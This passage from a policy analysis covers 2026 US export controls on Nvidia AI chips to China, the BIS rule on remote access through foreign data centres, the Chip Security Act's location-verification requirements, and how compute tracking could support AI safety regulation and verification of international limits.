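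Chinese companies reportedly received far fewer chips. With 10,000 H200s, a company could perform about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the same time, which is more than three times the estimate for GPT-4 but only about a seventh of the estimate for Grok 4. The American conditions had little to do with this, since BIS had approved far more chips than China let in. Critics were therefore right about how much the policy could have helped Chinese developers, though it helped them little in practice.

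Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) questions how much hardware matters. It argues that developers can make up for weaker chips with more efficient algorithms, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did, and that smuggling weakens the controls. It criticises the Biden administration for treating chips as a lasting chokepoint and the Trump administration for using them to bargain. But it accepts that the controls limit the computing power of Chinese companies. Extra chips still help a developer that has efficient algorithms, because it can use them to train a better model.

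Military use is harder to assess. The licensing policy bars sales to military users, but Tencent was already on the Pentagon's list of companies it links to the Chinese military when BIS approved its purchase. The Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD in June, after their approvals. The Pentagon and BIS therefore judged the same buyers differently, though BIS applies a different legal definition of a military user, and being listed doesn't prove that a company would use its chips for the military. Large technology companies also serve many customers from the same data centres, so BIS would have to rely heavily on the companies' own screening of those customers. Too few chips have arrived to tell whether that screening works.

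### Did the sales take chips from American customers?

Of the conditions, outsiders can best check the one on American supply. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* lists it among the questions its data can help answer. The data end with 2025, before Nvidia delivered any chips under the new policy, but they show how much spare capacity there was when BIS wrote the policy.

Logic wafers were the smallest constraint, because the H200 uses an older process than Nvidia's newest chips and the four main American designers used only a small share of advanced wafers in 2025. Packaging was a tighter constraint. At 10 chips per wafer, the rough average for 2027, the approved chips would need 88,000 CoWoS wafers, or about 7 percent of the lowest published estimate of TSMC's 2026 capacity. The wafer count is probably too high, because the H200 is smaller than newer AI chips and more fit on a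 wafer. The 3.44 million chips requested would have needed up to 27 percent of that capacity.

High-bandwidth memory was the hardest to spare, because the four designers were already taking nearly all of the world's supply by the end of 2025. If the approved chips were all H200s, they would contain as much of this memory as about 430,000 of Nvidia's B300s. The two chips use different types, but both types compete for the same factories. Making H200s for China would therefore have left less memory for other AI chips, unless Nvidia already had the H200s or their parts in stock.

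The condition's ban on diverting capacity covers foundries, a term that doesn't normally include makers of high-bandwidth memory. A memory shortage would matter under the other half of the condition, which forbids delays to American orders. But that half allows for normal lead times, and long waits are normal in a shortage. Nvidia's AI chips were already scarce in 2026, so it is hard to see how it could have made hundreds of thousands of new H200s for China without delaying other customers' orders.

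Nvidia's small reported sales suggest that little was diverted. The chips in Hong Kong could change that conclusion. If there really are 600,000, they contain enough memory for about 290,000 B300s, and neither American nor Chinese developers can use that memory. Nvidia may have built some of the chips before the shortage became severe, in which case American customers lost less.

### Why Nvidia stopped, and what Congress wants

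Nvidia announced the halt on 17 November. Huang had resigned on 12 November, and the board reinstated him 11 days later. Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. She gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The company also set up a board committee on national security and export controls. The day before the announcement, the government had announced new limits on Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres. Political pressure and the difficulty of getting the chips into China are both plausible explanations for the halt.

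Even after Huang's return, Nvidia hasn't said whether the halt is permanent, and the BIS policy doesn't oblige it to sell. Huang told lawmakers in early December that sales should have national security limits, but that America is stronger when its companies compete within them.

In December 2025, Representative Brian Mast, a Republican, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act to give Congress more control over these decisions. The bill would require the government to notify Congress before allowing adversaries to buy chips at least as capable as the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China. Lawmakers would then have 30 days to review the sale, much as they do with foreign arms sales, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026, despite White House opposition,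 according to Roll Call (2026). It was still going through Congress in July, according to Forkast. If it doesn't become law before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

The bill would give Congress a chance to object before chips leave the country. The public did not learn how many chips BIS had approved until November 2026, when Mast's committee released figures that were six months old. Notification would also help lawmakers check the claim that American customers lose nothing, if the government had to show them the exporter's evidence. Blocking a sale would be harder, because under the arms-sale procedure the president can veto a resolution against it. Congress therefore usually needs a two-thirds majority in both houses.

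Lawmakers are also investigating how the existing controls were enforced. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December, Huang acknowledged that computers containing Nvidia chips had probably reached China through other suppliers, but he denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted any. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had said the day before that the administration would investigate whether restricted chips had reached unauthorised recipients. Stricter H200 licences wouldn't stop such illegal trade, which has strengthened support for checks on where chips are.

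The senators also want to question the officials who approve the sales. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due to testify on 17 December, and the committee has authorised a subpoena in case he doesn't appear, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*. The committee's chairman has agreed to invite Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who reportedly disagrees with Lutnick about chip exports, according to China Money Network's *China Chip Controls Put Nvidia Leadership and U.S. Policy Under Congressional Scrutiny* (2026). Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, plans more public hearings once his party takes control of Congress in January, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026).

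## The November 2026 US rule on renting chips in foreign data centres

A Chinese company that can't import Nvidia's best chips can still use them over a network if someone else installs them abroad. The export rules restricted chips that a Chinese company bought, even for a data centre in another country, but they didn't clearly restrict chips that it only rented. BIS's interim final rule to close this gap took effect on 19 November 2026. An interim final rule takes effect before the public has commented on it, and comments on this one are due by 19 January 2027.

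### How Southeast Asia came to host Chinese computing

In October 2023 BIS extended its controls to chips sent to any country "for an entity" with headquarters in China. It didn't state whether a chip owned by a Malaysian firm and rented to a Chinese company was "for" the Chinese company. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand afterwards regularly appeared among the top ten importers of AI chips, far out of proportion to their economies. Some of those chips probably went on to China illegally, but a company that could rent them had less reason to smuggle them.

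HeadTopics' *Singapore Assesses Impact of New US AI Chip Export Rules* lists Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent among the companies that such data centres could legally serve. It describes Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, as the kind of business the US government wanted to stop. Megaspeed bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and built data centres across the region. Singapore has been investigating it since February 2025 over suspected false declarations about servers.

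In its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations says in Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) that he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS hadn't written. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, attributes the rule to the controversy over Jensen Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*.

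### Who needs a licence

The rule mainly requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips, or servers containing them, to any data centre outside the United States that they know will give restricted companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. Aggregate TPP is the total processing performance of all the chips added together. A supplier also counts as knowing if it is aware that such access is highly probable. Restricted companies are those with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran. BIS decides applications case by case.

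The obligation continues after delivery. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), it applies to anyone who holds the chips, including an operator that had no part in importing them. Suppose a data centre in Malaysia installs 2,000 H200s for European customers and later rents half of them to Alibaba. BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within Malaysia, so the operator needs a licence even though no chip has moved.

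This requirement also applies to American cloud companies at their foreign sites, but not at their sites in the United States, because chips installed there haven't been exported. As the rule is written, Alibaba could therefore rent those 1,000 chips in Texas without anyone needing a licence under it.

Two provisions make the rule harder to evade. BIS adds up the computing power of separate data centres that share work and resources as a unified whole, so a provider can't avoid the threshold by dividing one cluster among several buildings. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that the rule also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains or supplies models for a restricted one. Otherwise a Chinese developer could hire a Singaporean firm to rent the chips, train a model and send back the weights.

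The one notable exemption is for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products, posts or videos. A Chinese shopping site can rent any number of chips in foreign data centres to choose which products to show, as long as the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. The system must do nothing else, and it can't generate text, images, audio, video or software. But the same GPUs can run recommender systems and train generative models, so BIS depends on the operator to notice if a customer starts training a chatbot on them.

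Data centres that were already providing a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one may "face future export restrictions". BIS doesn't define a significant volume, though A&O Shearman thinks it reasonable to assume that this includes anything over 12 million TPP.

### What 12 million TPP amounts to

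The H200 and H100 each have a TPP of 15,832, so a data centre crosses the 12 million threshold with its 758th chip. The National Law Review puts Nvidia's newer B300 at 54,000 TPP, so 223 of those are enough, or just over three racks.

These are small installations. 758 H100s would draw about 1.3 megawatts at the 1,700 watts per chip that Epoch AI assumed for its 2030 forecast. In May 2025, BIS had advised exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. The limit also appears to apply to the total number of chips rented by all of a site's restricted customers, so ten Chinese start-ups renting 80 H200s each would put the site over it.

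Frontier training clusters are several hundred to a few thousand times larger than the threshold. Colossus 1 had about 260 times the threshold in the first half of 2025, and Colossus 2 had about 1,950 times by the end of November 2026. If 758 H200s ran for 100 days with eight-bit numbers at 40 percent of peak speed, they would perform 5.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about a quarter of the estimate for GPT-4's training run and a hundredth of the estimate for Grok 4's. At that rate, the chips would need more than a year to match GPT-4's run and about 26 years to match Grok 4's.

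To stop only frontier training runs, BIS could have set the threshold 50 times higher, which would still have kept a restricted company from matching Grok 4 in less than six months. The low threshold also covers experiments, smaller models and inference, and makes it harder to assemble a large cluster from many small rentals. A company could still rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected providers. Those chips would be poorly suited to training one large model, which requires them to exchange results constantly, but they would work well enough for running copies of a finished one.

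TPP measures speed, so the threshold doesn't depend on how long a customer rents the chips. A customer that rents 1,000 H200s for a week exceeds it, while one that rents 700 for a year stays below it despite getting 36 times as much computation.

### Licences for five countries

The second requirement depends on where the chips are going, regardless of their use. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk that someone will divert them. Suppliers already needed one for about 40 other countries, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). BIS will consider how well each country enforces its own export controls and how closely it works with American officials. The Commerce Secretary can add countries.

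Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States don't need this licence, but the supplier must send BIS a monthly report naming the companies involved and listing the chips' models, number, TPP and destination. A Malaysian cloud company therefore has to wait for a licence to equip a new data hall, while Microsoft can equip one nearby as soon as the chips arrive. Microsoft would still need a licence to rent chips totalling more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese company.

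The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage in all five countries, and some local operators may have to rent chips from them or lease buildings to them. It also gives BIS a better record of where the chips are. But it is based on the assumption that American ownership makes diversion less likely, and the only evidence for this in the rule is the monthly reports.

BIS also threatens governments that tolerate evasion. The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) lists import restrictions and further licence requirements among the possible penalties.

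### The AI Diffusion Rule and its country tiers

The new rule also formally removes the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security issued under the Biden administration in January 2025 as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The earlier rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into three groups.

| Group | Examples | Chips they could receive |
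|---|---|---|
| 18 allies and partners | Japan, Germany, Norway, Taiwan | No limit |
| Most other countries | Malaysia, Brazil, Poland | 790 million TPP per country by default |
| Arms-embargoed countries and Macau | China, Russia, Iran | Normally none |

Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) gives the figure of 790 million TPP, which equals about 50,000 H100s. A country could have received up to twice as much by making security commitments to the United States. Even then, its whole allocation would have supplied less than 7 percent of the computing power now at Colossus 2.

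Large companies from the United States and its allies could have applied for an authorisation to build almost anywhere. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), they would have had to keep at least 75 percent of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries, and could have put no more than 7 percent in any one country outside that group. A company with a million H100s could therefore have placed 250,000 outside the group, spread across at least four countries.

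These limits would have kept the largest training clusters in the United States and 18 other places. All five countries that now need licences were in the middle group, as was Poland, a NATO member. After the industry and partner governments protested, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule. Companies had been due to start complying that month.

The 2026 rule sets no national limits. A Polish data centre can buy as many GPUs as it can afford, provided it doesn't rent too many of them to restricted companies. Most countries are therefore much freer to host large clusters than they would have been under the Diffusion Rule. The new rule is stricter for Chinese customers in one respect, because the Diffusion Rule let a buyer in the middle group receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new threshold. The two amounts aren't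 strictly comparable, since the old limit applied to purchases and the new one applies to access.

### Whether BIS has the authority

BIS regulates exports, and for years it advised that selling computing capacity didn't count as exporting, because the provider sends the user no hardware, software or technology. It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would explicitly allow it to control access through cloud services. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it hasn't become law. WilmerHale says it is unclear whether BIS can impose every part of the rule without that law. A court could reasonably ask why BIS supported the bill if it already had this power.

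BIS replies that the rule is "a logical extension of existing controls", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which takes the wording from TechCrunch. BIS presents the rule as a control on chips and what people do with them. This is convincing for new shipments, because export licences have long depended on how the buyer will use the goods. It is less convincing when a foreign company has already installed its chips and changes only its customers. Even if BIS lost on that point, it could refuse to license the company's next shipment, and few AI data centres can go long without new chips.

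BIS also maintains that since 2023 suppliers have needed a licence if a restricted company was going to use more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it invites companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. If BIS is right, many rentals that the companies involved thought were legal were violations. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's assertions about earlier deployments contestable. They are hard to reconcile with the agency's advice on cloud computing, which the companies could have relied on in good faith.

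### Checking who the customers are

Under the rule, BIS expects a chip supplier to find out about the customers of the data centre it supplies. The data centre has to check whether restricted companies directly or indirectly own or control any of those customers, and the supplier must be able to give BIS the results. If the data centre refuses or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

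Many operators don't have this information. Malaysia's trade ministry doesn't yet have details of the Chinese customers of the country's data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, says operators didn't have to disclose such details before and most have signed confidentiality agreements. Some provide only the building, power and cooling, and may not know who ends up using the chips. Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their electricity use and GPU imports, but the government doesn't expect to introduce its data centre bill until 2027, after the 90 days end.

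The presumption against silence partly addresses this problem, because an operator that wants more chips now has a reason to collect the information. It should work well for a large tenant such as Tencent, whose ownership is public, but it will work less well for a new company with hidden owners, or for one that has real customers of its own and also trains a model for a Chinese developer. Establishing the facts can take a long time. Singapore is still investigating the Megaspeed case after nearly two years, and its digital minister, Josephine Teo, said that the server maker Supermicro had provided very little information, according to CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*.

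### Whether customers will turn to Chinese chips

Chinese experts quoted in the state newspaper Global Times predict that the rule could reduce American companies' sales without slowing China's progress in AI (*Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*). If Chinese developers can't rent Nvidia's chips abroad, they have more reason to buy from Huawei. Data centres in Southeast Asia could also install Chinese chips for their Chinese customers, and the American customer checks wouldn't apply to chips outside US jurisdiction.

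In the short run American companies would lose little, because Nvidia's AI chips are scarce and other buyers will take those that don't go to Malaysia. Chinese developers would lose more, because a company turned away in Malaysia would struggle to find equivalent chips at home, as Alibaba's licence applications suggested. The objection is stronger over several years, because Washington's rental limits would give Chinese chipmakers more customers, just as Beijing's import limits do.

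### How China and the host countries responded

China's foreign ministry called the rule "a typical act of economic coercion" on 17 November. According to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), the commerce ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures if the United States persists. It also argued that the rule departs from the consensus between the two countries' leaders.

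Singapore's reaction was milder. Its ministries said they were studying the rule and talking to affected companies and American officials. Teo wants legitimate businesses to keep "trusted access" to AI hardware and pointed out that about 6,000 American companies operate in Singapore.

Malaysia has more at stake. Data centre and cloud projects made up RM123.5 billion of the RM350.4 billion of investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. The bank CIMB estimates that, in the worst case, the rule could lower Malaysia's economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points. This case assumes that data centres suffer six months of disruption and builders postpone a quarter of the capacity under construction. The likely damage is smaller, because the largest cloud companies in Malaysia are mostly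 Western and use their capacity mainly for themselves, according to the second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan.

Malaysia's government at first asked Washington for clarification and promised to pass the answer on to its 117 approved data centre projects, as Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports. On 25 November Amir said "We will comply". Six days later Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies, but not limits on investment by companies from China or elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He was speaking mainly about chips that companies make in Malaysia, not chips that data centres import. Under the new rule, a Chinese company could still invest in a Malaysian data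 centre but would need Washington's permission to fill it with Nvidia's best chips.

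## The Chip Security Act and the use of chip control for AI safety

The November rule on renting chips requires data centre operators to report who their customers are. It also relies on the chips still being where the supplier sent them, which BIS has few ways to check. The Chip Security Act, which Congress was close to passing in early December 2026, would require every AI chip exported from the United States to have some way to check its location. The bill is meant to catch smugglers, but a government that knew where the world's AI chips were could also use that knowledge to oversee dangerous AI development. Researchers described this idea before the bill existed.

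### Why chips give governments a hold on AI

The February 2024 paper *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* has 19 authors, five of whom then worked at OpenAI. The paper bases its case on four properties of AI chips.

| Property | Why chips have it | What a safety regulator could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Detectable | Large training runs need thousands of chips, with heavy power and cooling | Find the sites that could train a dangerous model |
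| Excludable | Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it | Cut off a developer that breaks safety rules |
| Quantifiable | Anyone with access can count chips and measure their speed | Set a size of training run above which developers must report or run tests |
| Made by few firms | One or two companies dominate several steps of production | Register each chip at the factory and put legal duties on a handful of suppliers |

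The other ingredients of AI are harder to control than chips. Anyone can copy a published algorithm, and the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption method. Skilled researchers are hard to count usefully, and civil liberties rightly limit how far a state can control them.

The paper gives two reasons why policing only how people use a model after its release, as regulators do with most products, wouldn't be enough for the most severe risks. One copy of a model needs few chips, so once someone has stolen or published the weights, nobody can find all the places where it runs. The harm can also spread far beyond the computer running the model, for example if the model helps someone design a pathogen. Training a frontier model, by contrast, still requires a large, visible cluster.

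This argument works only for models that are dangerous because of their size. The paper accepts that a small, specialised model could also do great harm, and controls on large clusters would miss it. Its authors also disagree about which of the policies it describes are desirable.

### What the Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in the House a week later. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version on 26 March 2026 with no recorded opposition, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, as Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances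 Chip Security Act* (2026), chairman Brian Mast says that a country exporting advanced AI chips needs confidence that they won't end up with the Chinese military.

The bill has become more flexible. The table compares the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) with Huizenga's June 2026 proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

| | May 2025 | June 2026 |
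|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the requirement | 180 days | One year |
| What exported AI chips need | A mechanism that verifies their location | Site audits, statements from a trusted company, location checks by signal delay, or another reliable method |
| Checks on what chips are computing | Commerce Department must study them | Not mentioned |
| Altering chips that someone obtained illegally | Commerce Department must study it | No instruction to require kill switches or anything else that could hinder a chip |
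| Changes to hardware | No limit | No instruction to require them for location checks |
| Waiver | None | Possible if the rules unduly burden American competitiveness and other conditions hold |

Both versions of the Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it. The later version would also let the department require a report whenever a check fails to confirm that a chip is still in a permitted country.

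Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, the last leader who had to approve the move, agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence package. The package will also contain the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. A version that lawmakers circulated in November would have banned sales of the most advanced chips permanently, as Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Both chambers still have to pass the package, and negotiators hadn't yet published the final text. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Chip Security Act is likely to become law, but the vote may be close. The House passed its own version in July by only 219 to 206,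 according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version would cost the government $12 million from 2026 to 2031, mostly for ten extra staff at BIS who would write the rules, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports to Congress. Ten people can't inspect data centres around the world, so BIS would depend on companies' audits and automatic checks.

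### How a chip can show roughly where it is

The June text mentions "ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server". A server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The server checks the signature, which shows that the reply came from that chip, and measures how long the exchange took.

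No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres a second. The chip's greatest possible distance from the server is therefore:

distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the reply arrives after 20 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300,000 × 0.02 ÷ 2 = 3,000 kilometres away. The real distance is usually much shorter, because light travels through optical fibre at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, cables rarely run straight, and the chip needs time to sign. An operator can make a chip seem farther away than it is by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer.

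A 20-millisecond reply shows only that a chip is within 3,000 kilometres of the server, which is often too large an area to be useful. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip that replies to a Singapore server in that time could still be in southern China. A reply from Shenzhen over ordinary fibre would take at least 26 milliseconds, so the shorter time is good evidence that the chip is not there, but not proof. A chip in a data centre in the neighbouring Malaysian state of Johor could reply within 2 milliseconds, which would place it within 300 kilometres of the server and rule out southern China. The method therefore needs servers close to where chips are supposed to be.

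Even a precise result proves only that the device holding the key is nearby. If someone could copy the key, another device could respond in the chip's place, so the check is only as reliable as the hardware that protects the key. A chip that stops responding may be in China, or it may be broken or switched off, so an inspector would have to visit to find out. The check also can't show who is using the chip or what it is computing. GPUs in Johor would pass even if a Chinese company were renting them, so the United States also needs its rule on remote access.

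### Nvidia's objections and Nvidia's software

An industry group that includes Nvidia had said that tracking chips was untested and might be technically impossible, according to Eastland. Nvidia has since weakened that argument by announcing on 30 November that neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States must install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report where GPUs are. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Nvidia had already required the software for Southeast Asian companies that wanted to become official partners and get preferred access to its chips.

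Fleet Intelligence estimates a chip's location from network delays and data about the hardware. A program that customers install on their servers sends this information to Nvidia's cloud service. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the software works with three generations of chips, but that only the newer two, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, can prove their identity cryptographically. The H200, the chip at the centre of the dispute over sales to China, belongs to the oldest generation, Hopper, so the check is weaker for it.

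The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. That is less than 1 percent of the roughly 13 million AI chips that TSMC could package in 2026 alone. Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery but hasn't said how it will punish customers that refuse to cooperate. When the software was still voluntary, Jacobs wrote in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it was unlikely to stop smuggling because operators could decline to use it. Neoclouds that want more chips from Nvidia must now use it, but the requirement can't compel a buyer who gets chips through a middleman. Nvidia has shown that it can track cooperative customers, but the Act's success depends on whether tracking also works on uncooperative ones, and there is little public evidence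 on that.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that compulsory location checks could make chips and the systems that run on them less secure. A flaw in a mechanism required in every exported chip could expose data centres in many countries at once. The June text reduces this risk by accepting audits instead of software and by not calling for kill switches. Nvidia likewise designed Fleet Intelligence so that it can monitor GPUs but can't disable them.

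The ability to disable chips remotely would be very useful to a regulator trying to stop a dangerous training run, but the location checks now before Congress would not provide it. A hacker or a hostile government could misuse that ability to shut down computing at hospitals or banks, so the security objection is much more serious for the strong controls that some safety proposals need than for location checks.

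### From smuggled chips to large training runs

As a safety measure, the Act would cover the wrong chips. The June text exempts chips in the United States, where the five largest data centres in Epoch AI's estimates are. The Act would help BIS find a few thousand GPUs that had gone missing in Asia, but it would not help the agency learn what OpenAI or SpaceXAI was training in Texas or Tennessee.

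An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 required AI developers to tell the US government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. Owners of clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 50,000 H100s doing eight-bit arithmetic, also had to report each cluster's location and total computing power. A cluster of that size running at 40 percent of its peak speed would take 29 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, so the government would usually have known about a cluster before its owner could finish a reportable run. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

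Reporting by developers works better if someone else can confirm it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* proposes that cloud companies also identify their customers and report unusually large jobs. If a cloud company reported that a customer used 50,000 GPUs for two months, and the customer reported nothing, the regulator would know to question the customer. The check is weaker when a developer owns its data centres, as Google and SpaceXAI do, because the same company would make both reports.

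Congress is also considering rules that don't depend on the size of a training run. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to expand the reporting of safety incidents and require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. An auditor who examines a developer's work can spot dangers that a count of operations would miss, but has to know that the project exists. Records of where the large clusters are would help auditors find such projects.

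### Checking an agreed slowdown

A government can punish its own companies for false reports, but if several countries agreed to slow AI development, each would need a way to check that the others were complying. Each would also worry that proving its own compliance would give away military or commercial secrets. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* compares this to arms control, where treaties often depend on ways to show compliance. It suggests an international register of AI chips, and monitoring that would reveal whether a cluster was doing forbidden work without exposing the data or the model.

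How hard this would be depends on the size of the site. Suppose the countries agreed that nobody would train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. With eight-bit numbers at 40 percent of peak speed, 10,000 H100s would need about five months to exceed the limit. Inspectors could count the chips, make sure they had no fast link to another site, and return a few months later. Colossus 2 could exceed the same limit in about 24 hours, so occasional visits would not be enough and inspectors would have to monitor continuously what the chips were doing.

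If the agreement stopped all work at the largest sites, their electricity use would be enough to show whether they were complying, but services that many people rely on would also shut down. An agreement that allowed inference would have to distinguish it from training on the same chips. One difference is that the chips in a large training run constantly exchange results across the whole cluster, whereas a model serving customers can run on a small group of chips. The paper therefore suggests physical limits on the connections between chips, which would make it hard to combine many of them for one run. Post-training is harder to distinguish from inference because the model spends much of it generating answers, as it does when serving customers.

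Countries would also have to trust that there were no secret data centres. According to the paper, satellites would probably find most large sites, but a state could put one underground or inside another industrial building, and most large data centres contain ordinary computers rather than AI chips. A register that tracked chips from the factory would help, since TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, though it would have to include Chinese foundries too. The Chip Security Act wouldn't provide such a register, because it covers only chips under US export rules and the information would go to only one government.

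Limiting the production of new chips would be easier to verify than limiting their use, since there are few advanced chip plants and they are hard to hide. But it would take effect slowly. Companies had bought the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP over 100 days needs only about 14,600, less than a thousandth of the total. The existing chips will eventually fail or become too expensive to operate, but for several years after a ban on new ones, there would still be plenty for a large secret training run.

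### How long a limit on compute would last

Developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computation. If this algorithmic efficiency improved threefold a year, a result that takes 10²⁶ FLOP now would take 10²⁶ ÷ 3⁴, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four years from now. The table shows the effect on a 100-day run on racks of 72 Nvidia GB200s, assuming the chips don't improve.

| Years from now | FLOP for the same result | Racks needed |
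|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 81 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 27 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 9 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 3 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1 |

After three years, the run would fit below the low threshold that BIS set in November for renting chips to Chinese companies. After four years, it would fit in one cabinet that draws about as much power as a large shop. Satellites would not find it, and a regulator trying to find it would have to monitor universities and ordinary businesses.

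At the assumed threefold rate, a group with a tenth of a leading developer's compute could match the leader's result about two years later, and a group with a hundredth could do so after about four. A slower rate would give regulators more time. Chip controls would therefore delay the spread of a dangerous capability rather than prevent it. A delay of several years could still be very valuable if developers and governments used it to prepare defences, such as fixing software that the new models could attack.

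Better efficiency also weakens a slowdown even when developers comply. After four years under a fixed limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, a compliant developer could train a model that would have needed 81 times that much computation at the start. To hold capabilities steady, the countries would have to lower the limit every year and agree each time on how much efficiency had improved.

Training compute is also becoming a poorer guide to what a model can do. GPT-5 probably used less of it than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI relied more on post-training. A model can also do better on a hard task by using more computation to answer, which wouldn't count towards a limit on training. Regulators could count the compute used for post-training and for generating data with larger models, but they would need developers' internal records.

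Dispersed training is less of a threat to the basic argument. A regulator looking only for huge buildings might miss a training run spread across several linked sites. But the developer would need at least as many chips as for a run at one site, so the regulator could still use a register of chips and their owners to find out that the developer had enough for a forbidden run.

### Who would hold the controls

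People who distrust concentrated power have good reason to worry about this kind of regulation. A few firms already hold most AI compute, and licences for large training runs could add to their advantage by protecting them from new competitors, who would have fewer lawyers and less experience of dealing with regulators. The established firms might also persuade the regulator to write rules that suit them.

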